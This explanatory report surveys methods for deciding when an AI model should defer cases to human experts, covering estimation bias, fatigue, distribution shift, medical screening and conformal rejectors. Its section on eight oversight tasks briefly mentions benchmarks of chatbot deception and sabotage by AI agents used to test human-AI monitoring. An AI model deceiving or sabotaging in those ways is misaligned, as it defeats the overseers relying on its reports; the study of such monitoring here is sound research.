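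The opposite bias arises when a model learns from the labels of a panel whose members share a blind spot. The model copies their mistake and is scored as correct, while an outside doctor who gets the case right is scored as wrong. In both situations, the record measures agreement with particular people. Adding images labelled by the same panel makes that measurement more precise, but does not make it a better measure of accuracy.

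### A rejector that stops deferring stops learning

A system could instead update its estimates after each deferred case, but its routing then determines which evidence it receives. Suppose the model is known to be right 80% of the time on some type of case. The human is right 85% of the time, but her accuracy has to be estimated. The system defers ten cases to her, and from then on uses whichever party has the higher estimated accuracy. There is an 18% chance that she gets seven or fewer of the ten right. If she does, the system stops deferring, receives no more of her answers to correct its estimate, and is five percentage points less accurate on later cases of this type than if it had kept deferring.

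An overestimate of the human tends to get corrected. If she gets a lucky start, the system keeps deferring to her, and the additional cases reveal her real accuracy, provided the system eventually learns the true outcomes. Underestimates are less likely to be corrected, so a simple learner accumulates them over time.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* analyses a closely related problem, in which a language model answers queries and the system must learn how reliable those answers are at each level of confidence. The system learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the query to an expert, and only after the query has waited in the expert's queue. If a few lucky results make answers at one confidence level look reliable, the system accepts all such answers without sending them to the expert, so it never finds the errors that would correct its estimate.

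The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, guards against this with deliberate pessimism. For each confidence level, it assumes the lowest accuracy that the reviewed answers still make plausible. Write ĥ for the share of n reviewed answers that were right, and T for the total number of queries expected. The algorithm uses the smallest value q, no larger than ĥ, for which:

n × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T

Here kl(ĥ, q) measures how surprising a success rate of ĥ would be if the true rate were q. With 50,000 queries expected and 90% of reviewed answers right, the algorithm assumes an accuracy of 35% after 20 reviews, 76% after 200 and 86% after 2,000. It defers when the expected loss from errors at the assumed accuracy is greater than the loss from a review, including the delay that one more query causes for others in the queue.

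The paper compares the algorithm with a system that knows every accuracy from the start. If each confidence level is clearly on one side of the threshold for deferring, the extra loss from having to learn the accuracies grows at most with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the upper limit on that loss roughly doubles between a thousand queries and a million. If some levels are very close to the threshold, the limit grows with the square root of the number of queries and becomes about 32 times as large over the same range. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better.

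The experiments used Qwen models on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. The analysis assumes that the expert is always right, so KL-PBD learns only the model's accuracy. Learning the competence gap between the model and the expert would require a source of correct answers other than the expert. The system would also need the opposite bias for the expert, assuming she is as good as the evidence still allows, so that it keeps receiving her answers.

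### Inputs that no longer resemble the records

Records also go out of date, for example when a clinic buys a new camera or fraudsters change tactics. A rejector trained on the old cases may then misjudge both the model and the human, with no sign of the error in its scores.

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested whether rules based only on the model's uncertainty cope better with such changes. They compared two learned deferral methods with five ways of measuring uncertainty, using 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. A good method should defer the images that the model would get wrong, so accuracy on the remaining images should rise as the method defers more.

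On ordinary test images, both learned methods deferred the right images at first but got worse as they deferred more, one beyond about 15% of cases and the other beyond about 40%. One of them had learned a shortcut: it deferred mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. Three of the uncertainty measures improved steadily with more deferral, while Monte Carlo dropout, a popular measure, got worse.

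The researchers then blurred the test images or added random noise. Blur had little effect. With noise, one learned method consistently deferred images that the model would have classified correctly, and only two of the five uncertainty measures still worked as intended. One of those two produced values so small that setting a threshold would be impractical. On real photographs from a different camera, none of the models classified well enough for a meaningful test of deferral.

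This is evidence against the two learned methods, but it reveals little about estimating human competence. The study included no real or simulated human experts, and both training losses assigned a fixed penalty to deferral, so the learned methods were solving Chow's problem of when to refuse a case. Even an uncertainty measure that detects every unfamiliar image does not show whether the human would do better on those images.

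### Switching rules when a case looks unfamiliar

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system should change its deferral rule depending on how familiar a case is. Pearson's thesis (2024), which has the same main title, describes two methods in detail. Both measure how closely a new case resembles the training data.

- **Switching.** If the case is too unlike the training data, it goes straight to a human, whatever the rejector estimates. Otherwise ordinary learned deferral applies.
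- **Shrinking.** The system keeps one rule throughout, but moves its estimates of everyone's accuracy towards 50% as cases become less familiar.

Pearson tested them on synthetic applications for bank accounts that a fraud model had flagged as suspicious, and altered 20% of the test cases to imitate a change in the data. Each run used five simulated analysts from a pool of 15. Each analyst had labelled a fifth of the training cases, and the system deferred 40% of the test cases. The table gives the average cost of errors per 100 cases, where a missed fraud costs 1 and a wrongly rejected customer about 0.06.

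| Alteration | Learned deferral | Deferring unfamiliar cases only | Switching | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical fields only | 5.07 | 5.23 | 4.81 | 4.80 |
| All fields, low | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.18 | 5.17 |
| All fields, medium | 5.84 | 5.71 | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| All fields, high | 5.89 | 5.75 | 4.83 | 5.48 |

Switching cut the cost by 18% compared with learned deferral when the alterations were large. In a wider set of tests, learned deferral did better than the rule that defers only unfamiliar cases in 94% of scenarios with milder alterations and high deferral rates. The latter rule did better in 78% of scenarios with medium or high alterations. Neither was best in every scenario, which supports switching.

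The size of the gain depends on how Pearson built the simulated analysts. On heavily altered cases, the model's AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.50, no better than chance. Pearson designed the analysts to be less affected, so sending them these cases was bound to help. Gao and colleagues also propose sending unfamiliar cases to humans, and cite research in which people outperformed algorithms at pricing quotes with unusual characteristics. Researchers have to measure for each task whether people keep their advantage, for example on a blurred scan or a new type of fraud.

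Familiarity checks also miss changes that leave the inputs looking normal. If fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers, their applications will resemble the legitimate ones in the training data, and the system will treat them as familiar. Only new outcomes can show that the relationship between inputs and fraud has changed.

### Humans who tire

The human's accuracy can fall during a single shift. A rejector can allow for the time of day by taking it as an input, as in Mou and colleagues' work. Fatigue from workload is harder to handle, because each deferral adds to it and so affects the human's accuracy on later cases. The rule from the first section, which defers whenever the human is more likely to be right, is then no longer optimal.

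For example, a shift might have 200 cases in random order. The model is right on 88% of the 150 easy cases and 60% of the 50 hard ones. The human is right on 90% of the first 50 cases she handles and 70% after that, when she is tired. The usual rule defers the first 50 cases to her because 90% is higher than the model's accuracy on either kind of case, but most of those 50 are easy. After that, it defers only the hard cases. On average, this adds about 8 correct answers to what the model would get alone. Deferring only the 50 hard cases from the start would add 15, with fewer deferrals.

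Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, learns to plan in this way. Its rejector receives the image and the number of cases the human has already handled. It trains by trial and error on simulated shifts of 100 or 200 cases. It gets a point for each correct answer, and there are limits on how much work it can send to the human. In the simulation, the human's accuracy rises briefly as she warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve.

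The researchers compared FALCON with four deferral methods that assume constant human accuracy, averaging accuracy over all possible splits of the work. On the four image datasets it led the best alternative by between 0.9 and 3.0 points. The advantage was larger when the simulated human tired than when her accuracy stayed high. These are the results on CIFAR-100 for fatigue patterns that the researchers had not trained the methods on specifically:

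| Simulated human | FALCON | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Rapid fatigue | 71.7 | 67.5 |

All the humans were simulated, even for datasets that include real people's labels. One check used a fatigue curve from a study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but the simulated readers were given images of colon tissue, not mammograms.

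The simulated human's chance of error also depended only on workload, not on the image. FALCON therefore had to learn when she was tired and which images the model was likely to get wrong, but it did not have to learn which images she was better at. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people tire differently and that difficult cases are more tiring. Their simulation also leaves out recovery during a shift, so it cannot show when a break would help more than deferring another image to her.

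### Which gaps more data would close

More records of the same kind reduce errors due to chance. They make the estimates for each region more precise, compensate for answers missing at random and, over time, reveal a new expert's strengths. A rejector can also learn from them to account for fatigue, if each record includes how many cases the human had already handled.

More records do not help when the way an organisation collects them hides the answer. Ten more years of declined purchases would still not show which were fraudulent, and a larger archive of hard cases would still contain no easy ones. The added records only make the wrong estimate look more certain. Correcting these errors takes different data, such as human answers on randomly chosen cases, or biopsy results in place of a panel's vote. Some of this data is expensive. To learn how often declined purchases are fraudulent, a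 shop would have to approve a random sample of them and accept the losses. If the human relies on private information, the resulting routing error remains until someone records that information.

An organisation can spend only so long collecting records before the model or the human changes. If it replaces the model, it can run the new one on old cases and compare the results with the existing human answers, as long as the new model did not train on those cases. But if the human's accuracy changes, her old answers no longer show how accurate she is now. At 50 cases a day, detecting a five-point accuracy gap in each of ten regions takes about seven months. If her accuracy shifts by five points during that time, the estimate will average her old and new accuracy, although only the new one matters for the next case.

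## How well do deferral rules pick the more capable party in practice?

A deferral system can raise accuracy without routing well. If the model is much less accurate than the human, even handing cases to the human at random will improve on the model alone. A fairer test compares the system with whichever of the two is more accurate when answering every case. If the system is more accurate than the model but not the human, giving the human every case would be more accurate.

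Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, show where a gain over the model comes from:

gain over the model = share of cases deferred × (human's accuracy − model's accuracy on those cases)

The same arithmetic on the cases the model keeps gives the gain over the human:

gain over the human = share of cases kept × (model's accuracy − human's accuracy on those cases)

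Complementarity requires both gains to be positive, so an evaluation needs both parties' answers on the deferred cases and on the rest.

### The hindsight oracle

Routing affects the result only when exactly one party is right. These are the cases counted earlier as opportunity (only the human is right) and risk (only the model is right). The hindsight oracle routes every one of these cases correctly, and papers often report its score as the potential of human-AI teamwork.

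That score can be badly misleading. Suppose the model and the human are each right on a random 70% of cases, and nothing about a case indicates who will be right. Both are right on 49% of cases, only the human on 21%, only the model on 21%, and neither on 9%. The oracle therefore scores 91%. But whichever party a rule picks has a 70% chance of being right, so every possible rule scores 70%, and the 21-point gap is due entirely to chance.

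In real data, some of the difference between the oracle and the better party reflects lasting strengths that a rule could learn. The rest comes from slips, lucky guesses and mistakes in the answer key. The oracle therefore sets an upper limit on the gain from routing, but it can't be used to predict how much of that gain a rule could achieve.

### A gain in fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker built at Google DeepMind searched the web and produced 50 verdicts per sentence. Its answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that matched that answer. 475 people recruited online also rated the sentences, without AI help, giving an average of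 5.5 ratings per sentence. Their majority vote counted as the human answer.

The combined system used the human answer for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The last column below is calculated from the published figures in the other two.

| Who answers | All 1,918 sentences | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.4% |
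| Human majority | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |
| Combined system | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92.4% |

The whole gain comes from the 280 low-confidence sentences, which make up 14.6% of the set. The humans were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on these sentences, which raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences. Almost half of the AI's errors were in this group. Confidence worked as a routing signal here because the AI's accuracy fell by 32 points on the low-confidence sentences, while the humans' fell by only 11.

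The 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings, at 5.5 ratings per sentence. The raters averaged about 25 ratings an hour, so getting 30 more sentences right took about 60 hours of human work.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably overstates the gain somewhat. They acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it. However, the combined system also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds below 0.74, so the gain does not depend on that exact value. The combined system reached 90.3% in a later round with more practised raters and the same threshold, though that round tested the threshold only on new human answers, not on new sentences.

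### Eight oversight tasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) is a much broader test, with 3,957 items from eight datasets chosen to resemble the work of overseeing AI systems. For some items, raters judge whether a chatbot is being deceptive, and for others, whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous task. The researchers recruited 416 people online and took the most common answer among three raters per item. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

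| Who is right | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.8% |
| Only the humans | 12.7% |
| Only Sonnet | 15.5% |
| Neither | 22.0% |

Sonnet alone scored 65.3%, the humans 62.5% and the hindsight oracle 78.0%. Exactly one party was right on 28.2% of items. Sonnet was right on 55% of these (15.5 of the 28.2 points), so a rule must pick the correct party on more than 55% of them to beat Sonnet alone. A rule that picked correctly on 60% of them would score 66.7% overall, and 80% would raise the score to 72.4%.

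The researchers tried three rules. The first followed whichever party was more confident, the second deferred to the human when the model's confidence was below a threshold, and the third predicted each party's chance of being right from both confidence scores. They applied these rules to 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. Half of the combinations used people who had received AI help. For each combination, the researchers kept the rule that did best on the test items. This choice favours routing, but the systems still averaged 0.3 points below the better single party.

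This yardstick is strict because it lets the better party differ between datasets. With all 3,163 test items pooled, following the more self-consistent party gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 64.6% for unassisted humans. The gain over Sonnet closes only about 7% of the gap between Sonnet and the oracle, which scored 79.1%.

Results on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, show why the choice of baseline matters. The same rule raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 67.0% to 70.0%, but the humans alone scored 71.0%, so deferring every question would have been more accurate.

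### Where the routing signals failed

The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. Recalibrating the scores made the probabilities more accurate on average across datasets, but did not consistently improve this separation.

Low confidence from the model also didn't reliably mean that the human was better. On CulturalBench items where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, the humans were right in 33 of their disagreements with Sonnet, and Sonnet was right in 17. On reasoning puzzles with the same low agreement, the humans were right in 11 and Sonnet in 17. A single threshold on Sonnet's confidence would defer both groups of items to the humans, which would improve accuracy on CulturalBench but reduce it on the puzzles.

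Other errors came with high confidence. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that the humans got right. The rule that compares confidence broke ties in the model's favour, so it never used those human answers.

Some of the rules left almost every item to the model. With Gemini, the threshold rule sent only 54 of the 3,163 test items to humans. The rule that predicted each party's chance of being right sent none, so it missed all 418 items that only the humans got right.

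#### Routers trained on a model's internal activity

The researchers also worked with Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model whose internal activity they could read. In one method, they trained an add-on to estimate whether Qwen's answer was right and compared that estimate with the humans' confidence. Another method, the question-only router, used Qwen's internal activity from before it answered to predict whether a human would do better. This router is close to a learned rejector in the sense used here.

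| Dataset | Qwen alone | Humans alone | Trained confidence | Question-only router | Hindsight oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attune (preferred chatbot replies) | 41.0% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 45.1% | 62.1% |
| BBEH-Safety (reasoning puzzles) | 40.3% | 39.9% | 41.6% | 44.1% | 56.7% |
| CulturalBench (cultural knowledge) | 61.5% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| FACTS (factual questions) | 7.9% | 80.4% | 75.8% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
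| Liar's Bench (deception) | 36.9% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Diff-Aware (bias) | 48.3% | 37.9% | 39.7% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| SafeAgentBench (unsafe robot tasks) | 76.9% | 84.7% | 85.5% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by AI agents) | 63.8% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 83.8% |

Neither method consistently beat the better single party. The question-only router sent 95.8% of questions to humans. Compared with sending every question to humans, it gained 36 correct answers and lost 23, a net gain of 13 in about 3,150 questions. It was trained on only 794 questions from several datasets, roughly the number needed to detect a five-point gap in a single region. On SHADE-Arena, the trained confidence method produced scores for only 63 of the 105 items and left the rest to Qwen, so its result there is less impressive than it looks.

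A further test, on items from an earlier study, suggests that it is harder to predict whether a human will be right than whether the model will. The trained confidence estimate predicted Qwen's correctness with an AUROC of 0.73, while a similar predictor for humans reached only 0.61.

#### Routing by the content of the question

In another approach, the language model GPT-5.4-mini, which also supplied the AI answers in this test, read each question and chose whether a person or the AI should answer it. Its instructions listed the kinds of questions on which people had beaten AI in previous research, such as those about facts that anyone can look up online.

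Averaged over the eight datasets, this router scored 1.1 points below the AI alone and 3.3 points above the humans alone, and neither difference was statistically significant. It scored 15 points below the oracle. On Liar's Bench, it scored 4.6 points above the AI but 7 points below the humans.

The categories in the instructions were also hard to apply. When the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, 20 of 54 logic puzzles switched from one party to the other. GPT-5.4-mini described the same puzzles as careful step-by-step work when it chose the human and as formal reasoning when it chose the AI.

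#### Patterns that a better rule could use

Sonnet's own answers gave some indication of which party was right on CulturalBench, which asks whether each of several statements is true. When Sonnet marked more than one statement as true, the humans were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and the humans in 20. A rule that deferred to the humans only when Sonnet marked more than one statement as true would have picked the right party in 229 of these 272 disagreements, or 84%.

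The researchers found this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new questions. Human help may also be unnecessary, because 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one true statement, and telling the model to expect one might remove many of the same errors.

A similar pattern appeared in reports from simulated stock traders in Liar's Bench. If the system had deferred every report that Sonnet flagged as deceptive, it would have corrected 31 false alarms and lost four correct detections.

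### What limits these results

The raters were members of the public, and specialists might have had larger and more predictable advantages. The researchers also kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, which excluded, for example, a test of hidden flaws in computer code on which the model scored 95.8%. Humans could correct at most 4.2% of cases on such a task, so the 12.7% opportunity is not typical of oversight work. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which will have changed the size of the opportunity and which cases it includes.

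Errors in the answer key also inflate the oracle's score. The researchers required labels to be at least 90% accurate, so many apparent human or model successes could be labelling mistakes. In Attune, which supplies 800 of the items, the "right" answer is the reply that one person preferred, and the raters did not see the earlier conversation that person had read.

Pairing Sonnet with Gemini gave an oracle score of 74.9% on the test items, while pairing either model with humans gave 78.1% to 79.1%. Human answers added more than a second model's did, but much of the oracle's advantage did not depend on the second source being human.

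### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' results are closer than they first appear. Routing gained 1.6 points in Jain and colleagues' study and 0.9 points across the pooled test items in the later one. On FACTS, the dataset most like Jain and colleagues' task, following the more self-consistent party gave 85.8% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for Sonnet alone and 80.4% for the humans. Gemini scored 89.2% alone, and the same rule added only 0.4 points.

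The studies also fitted and tested their rules differently. Jain and colleagues looked for a threshold that worked on one task and tested it on that same task. The later study fitted its rules on pooled training items from six datasets, then applied them to new items from all eight. A threshold that suits fact-checking may be wrong for deception or cultural knowledge, where the same confidence corresponds to a different gap between human and model competence.

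Jain and colleagues also based their confidence score on 50 verdicts per sentence, while the later study's self-consistency score used five. With five answers to a yes-or-no question, the majority share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, so the score cannot distinguish an answer the model nearly always gives from one it gives nine times in ten.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the data do not show how much each contributed. The clearest difference is that people in the fact-checking study stayed fairly accurate where the AI became unreliable, while people solving the reasoning puzzles did not.

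Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, studied a simpler task. A language model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze and tried to get either figure to a target quickly. Only one figure could move per turn, and the model decided which. It received the full map, so it could identify the better party by working out whose route was shorter.

Three models that could solve the mazes alone almost always moved their own figure first when the routes were equal or theirs was shorter. When the person's route was two steps shorter, these models gave the person the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games. Command R, a weaker model that solved only 22% of mazes alone, did not vary who moved first according to whose route was shorter.

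The experiment is small, with four of the paper's authors as the human players, and a shorter path is much easier to identify than a more accurate doctor. It still separates two sources of misrouting. The capable models responded to a visible advantage but kept the first move in about a fifth of the games where the person was better placed.

### Medical screening

Medicine has produced some of the largest reported gains. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) presents CoDoC, a system that learns when to use an AI's reading of a scan and when to leave the case to clinicians. Compared with the British practice of having two readers examine each mammogram, with a further step to settle disagreements, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives while missing the same share of cancers, and it reduced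 clinicians' workload by 66%. It also improved on the AI alone.

These results came from past cases. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical and the British mammograms as de-identified records. The study shows that routing could have helped on those records, but clinicians did not use the system when they made their decisions.

In a glaucoma study, *MPD2-Router*, Zhan (2026) trained a rejector to choose between an AI and up to 12 human experts. The rejector based its choice on the AI's uncertainty, image quality, measurements of the optic nerve and signs that the image was unlike the training data. On 899 test images from three collections, the AI alone was 75.5% accurate. The combined system was 96.0% accurate and deferred 43.7% of cases to the experts.

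The main results do not include the experts working alone, so they do not show whether the system beat the better single party. Another of Zhan's experiments allows a rough comparison. A version trained with no penalty for using human time and no limit on deferral sent 96.4% of cases to experts and averaged 93.4% accuracy over ten training runs. The full system averaged 94.7% and deferred 47.7% of cases. This suggests that routing added about one point to the experts' accuracy and roughly halved their work, and that most of the 20-point improvement over the AI came from using experts at all.

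The AI was easy to outperform because Zhan had trained it on only one of the three collections. Its accuracy was 88.2% on that collection, 73.2% on the second and 49.1% on the third. The second collection had real decisions from five ophthalmologists, and the system reached 95.8% on those images. The third had no expert diagnoses, so Zhan generated labels to stand in for them.

Accuracy also hides a change in the kinds of error. The published rates imply these counts for the 133 images with glaucoma and the 766 without:

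| System | Missed glaucoma | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 9 | 211 |
| Combined system | 15 | 21 |

Routing removed 190 false alarms and added six missed cases. That is an improvement unless one missed case is worse than about 32 false alarms. Zhan's cost measure gives a missed case more weight than a false alarm, but much less than 32 times as much.

Evidence from live screening is scarcer. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports a prospective study, published in March 2026, in which researchers followed patients over time instead of analysing old records. The AI cleared low-risk mammograms, and radiologists read only the remaining third. The cancer detection rate rose by 15% and the recall rate by nearly 15%, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

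This is good evidence that the whole arrangement can work in a clinic, but weaker evidence that the routing chose the more capable party. Leaving mammograms unread cannot by itself increase the number of cancers found, so the increase must have another source, such as a change in how radiologists read the remaining exams. As in the Dutch experiment described earlier, the rule also relied on the AI's assessment of risk instead of comparing the AI with the radiologist on each image.

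### Measuring the effect of deferral

An organisation that already runs a deferral system needs to know whether deferring a case improved the answer. Palomba and colleagues treat this as a causal question and compare the human's answer on each deferred case with the one the model would have given. If the model can still be run on those cases, the average difference in accuracy is the effect of deferral on them.

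One study tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real datasets, and examined the most accurate method on each. On CIFAR-10H, humans were 1.9 points more accurate than the model over all images, but 26.5 points more accurate on the roughly 10% of images that the system deferred to them. Deferring those images made the system about 2.7 points more accurate than the model alone and about 0.8 points more accurate than the humans alone. Results were similar on a hate speech dataset.

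On galaxy images, where the model was better overall, deferring more than about 30% of cases lowered accuracy. When 10% were deferred, humans were 9.6 points more accurate than the model on those images, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the study's hundreds of tests.

An average can also hide differences between groups of patients. On chest X-rays, deferring about 20% of cases improved accuracy on those cases by 20.9 points overall. The improvement was 26.2 points for men, but smaller and not statistically significant for women. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helped male but not female patients. The evidence that it didn't help women is weak, because a positive but uncertain estimate is compatible with a real benefit. Showing that the effect differs by sex would require directly testing the difference between the two groups.

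#### When one party's answers are missing

Often nobody has both the model's and the human's answers for the same cases. A hospital that lets a model decide some cases has no doctors' opinions on them, and an outside auditor may not get the model's answers on deferred cases. Palomba and colleagues propose using *regression discontinuity*, a method from economics, to compare cases just on either side of the deferral threshold.

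Suppose a rejector gives every case a score and defers those that score 0.7 or more. Cases at 0.69 and 0.71 should be similar, but the model answers the first and a doctor answers the second. If accuracy jumps from 80% just below the threshold to 88% just above it, the doctor is about eight points better on borderline cases, and the hospital should defer more of them. If accuracy drops at the threshold, the hospital should defer fewer. The jump is close to zero at the most accurate threshold, because the doctor and the model are about equally accurate on the borderline cases there.

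On the synthetic data, the method correctly showed whether the system was deferring too much or too little. When the system deferred 80% of cases, humans were 35.6 points worse than the model at the threshold, a sign of too much deferral. When it deferred 40%, they were 48.5 points better, a sign of too little. The system was most accurate when it deferred between 50% and 60%.

On the real datasets, most of the estimates were too uncertain to support a clear recommendation, partly because few test cases lay near the threshold. The method also assumes that neither party's accuracy would change abruptly at the threshold for some other reason, an assumption that can be disproved with data but not confirmed. It measures only borderline cases, so it will not detect that the model is confidently wrong about a group of patients whose scores are far below the threshold.

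## What can a system do when it cannot tell who is more capable?

An ordinary rejector assigns every case to either the model or the human. It defers to the human whether it estimates a 51% or a 99% chance that the human is the better choice, although at 51% the decision is hardly better than a coin toss. A system could also estimate how reliable the rejector is on each case and handle the doubtful ones differently. It might leave them unanswered, ask both the model and the human, seek an outside opinion or use a fixed default.

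### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers that contains the true answer with a chosen frequency. Suppose a model gives a probability to each possible diagnosis of a skin lesion, and a clinic wants sets that contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. It can build them in four steps:

1. Collect 99 images with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. These are the *calibration cases*.
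2. Give each image a score, equal to 1 minus the model's probability for the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Say it is 0.7.
4. For a new image, include every diagnosis whose score would be 0.7 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives 92% to a harmless mole, the set contains only that diagnosis. If it gives 45% to melanoma, 40% to a mole and 15% to something else, the set contains the first two.

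The method works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. So 90% of the time that score is among the 90 lowest, and in those cases the set includes the true diagnosis. The formal assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the 100 images is equally likely. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but a bad model produces larger sets. If the clinic changes its camera, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds, so the system would also need something like Pearson's rule of switching policies on unfamiliar cases.

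### A rejector that can return both parties

*Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies this method to the rejector. The possible answers are "model" and "human" instead of diagnoses, and the rejector can return one or both. Their 2024 workshop version uses the one-vs-all loss, whose "defer" output estimates the human's accuracy.

For each case, a simple rejector of this kind could estimate the probability that the human is right, given that exactly one party is. Its calibration cases would be past cases where exactly one party was right. Each case's score would be 1 minus the probability the rejector gave the party that was right. If the cutoff for 90% coverage is 0.65, the set includes each party whose estimated probability is at least 0.35.

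| Probability for the human | Probability for the model | Set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Human |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Both |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | Model |

An ordinary rejector would defer the first two cases alike. This one defers only the first and marks the second as doubtful.

Fang and Nalisnick consider two responses when the set contains both the model and the human. The system can use *abstention*, giving no answer and leaving the case to some other process, or *consensus*, asking both and accepting their answer if they agree. The workshop version improved on ordinary learning to defer on CIFAR-10, and the 2026 paper reports safer decisions on tasks ranging from image classification to hate speech. Both responses are forms of selective prediction, which is usually measured by accuracy on the cases the system answers. A gain on that measure is not a gain for the whole workload, because someone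 still has to handle the unanswered cases.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose 80% of a clinic's cases are of a common type and 20% are of a rare one. If the sets contain the right party in 97.5% of the common cases but only 60% of the rare ones, overall coverage is still 90%. The guarantee therefore does not apply to any single patient or to the rare type as a whole.

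Setting a separate cutoff for each group gives each group its own guarantee, but requires calibration cases from every group. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sets a separate cutoff for each class of answer. Someone also has to define the groups in advance.

Coverage also differs from accuracy in the cases where the system chooses one party. With two options, a conformal set can contain one, both or neither, and *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) works out the error rate for sets that contain exactly one. A set with both options is never wrong, so all the errors fall on the other sets. If 600 of 1,000 sets contain both parties and none is empty, 90% coverage allows 100 errors among the remaining 400. The system could then choose the wrong party in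 a quarter of the cases where it makes a choice.

A set can also contain both parties when one is clearly more capable. In region C of the earlier example, the model is right 60% of the time and the human 80%. If their errors are independent, only the human is right on 32% of cases and only the model on 12%, so the human is the right choice in 73% of the cases where the choice matters. With a cutoff of 0.65, the set contains only the human. If the clinic asks for 95% coverage and the cutoff rises to 0.75, the set contains both, even though deferring is still clearly the better choice. The conformal rejector predicts who will be right on a particular case, which is harder than telling who is right more often.

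### Separating hard cases from unclear ones

Abstaining makes sense if nobody could answer reliably, but it forgoes a reliable answer if the human could give one. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) separates these situations by splitting the model's expected loss into two parts. The *irreducible* part would remain even if the model predicted the true probability of every answer. The *reducible* part is the rest, which comes from the model's shortcomings.

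The system then takes whichever of three actions costs least. Answering costs the model's whole expected loss. Escalating to a stronger party costs only the irreducible part, plus a charge for that party's time. Abstaining costs a fixed penalty. In this example, escalating costs 0.05 and abstaining 0.30, in units of one error:

| Type of case | Irreducible | Reducible | Cost of answering | Cost of escalating | Cost of abstaining |
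|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.06 | 0.02 | **0.08** | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Hard for the model | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | **0.10** | 0.30 |
| Inherently unclear | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.43 | **0.30** |

The model's expected loss is 0.40 on both of the last two types, so a rule based on its total uncertainty would treat them alike. Escalating the unclear cases results in a higher loss than letting the model guess.

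#### Why it needs several labels per input

Suppose a model gives a 50% probability of "yes" to every image in two batches. In the first batch, annotators are evenly split on each image. In the second, they all agree on each image, answering yes for half of the images and no for the rest. With one label per image, the batches look identical because half of the labels are yes in both. With two independent labels per image, annotators contradict each other on half of the first batch and on none of the second, so only the second batch is worth escalating.

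Peale and colleagues therefore use a calibration set in which every input has several labels. They group the inputs by the model's predicted answer and its confidence, with ten confidence levels per answer. For each group they store the model's predictions and the spread of labels on each input, and use these to estimate both parts of the loss. The system applies the cost of human time and the penalty for a missed cancer only when it chooses an action, so an organisation can change either without retraining anything.

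Having only a few labels can make an ambiguous image look clear. If 80% of annotators would label an image "yes", five of them will all say yes about a third of the time. Peale and colleagues recommend a correction for small numbers of labels, but used plain averages in their experiments.

#### The regret bound

The method comes with a limit on its *regret*, the extra cost compared with a better-informed rule. Let B be the largest possible loss on one case. Let ε be the largest distance, over all groups, between the estimated mix of label probabilities and the true mix. Then:

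average extra cost per case ≤ B × ε

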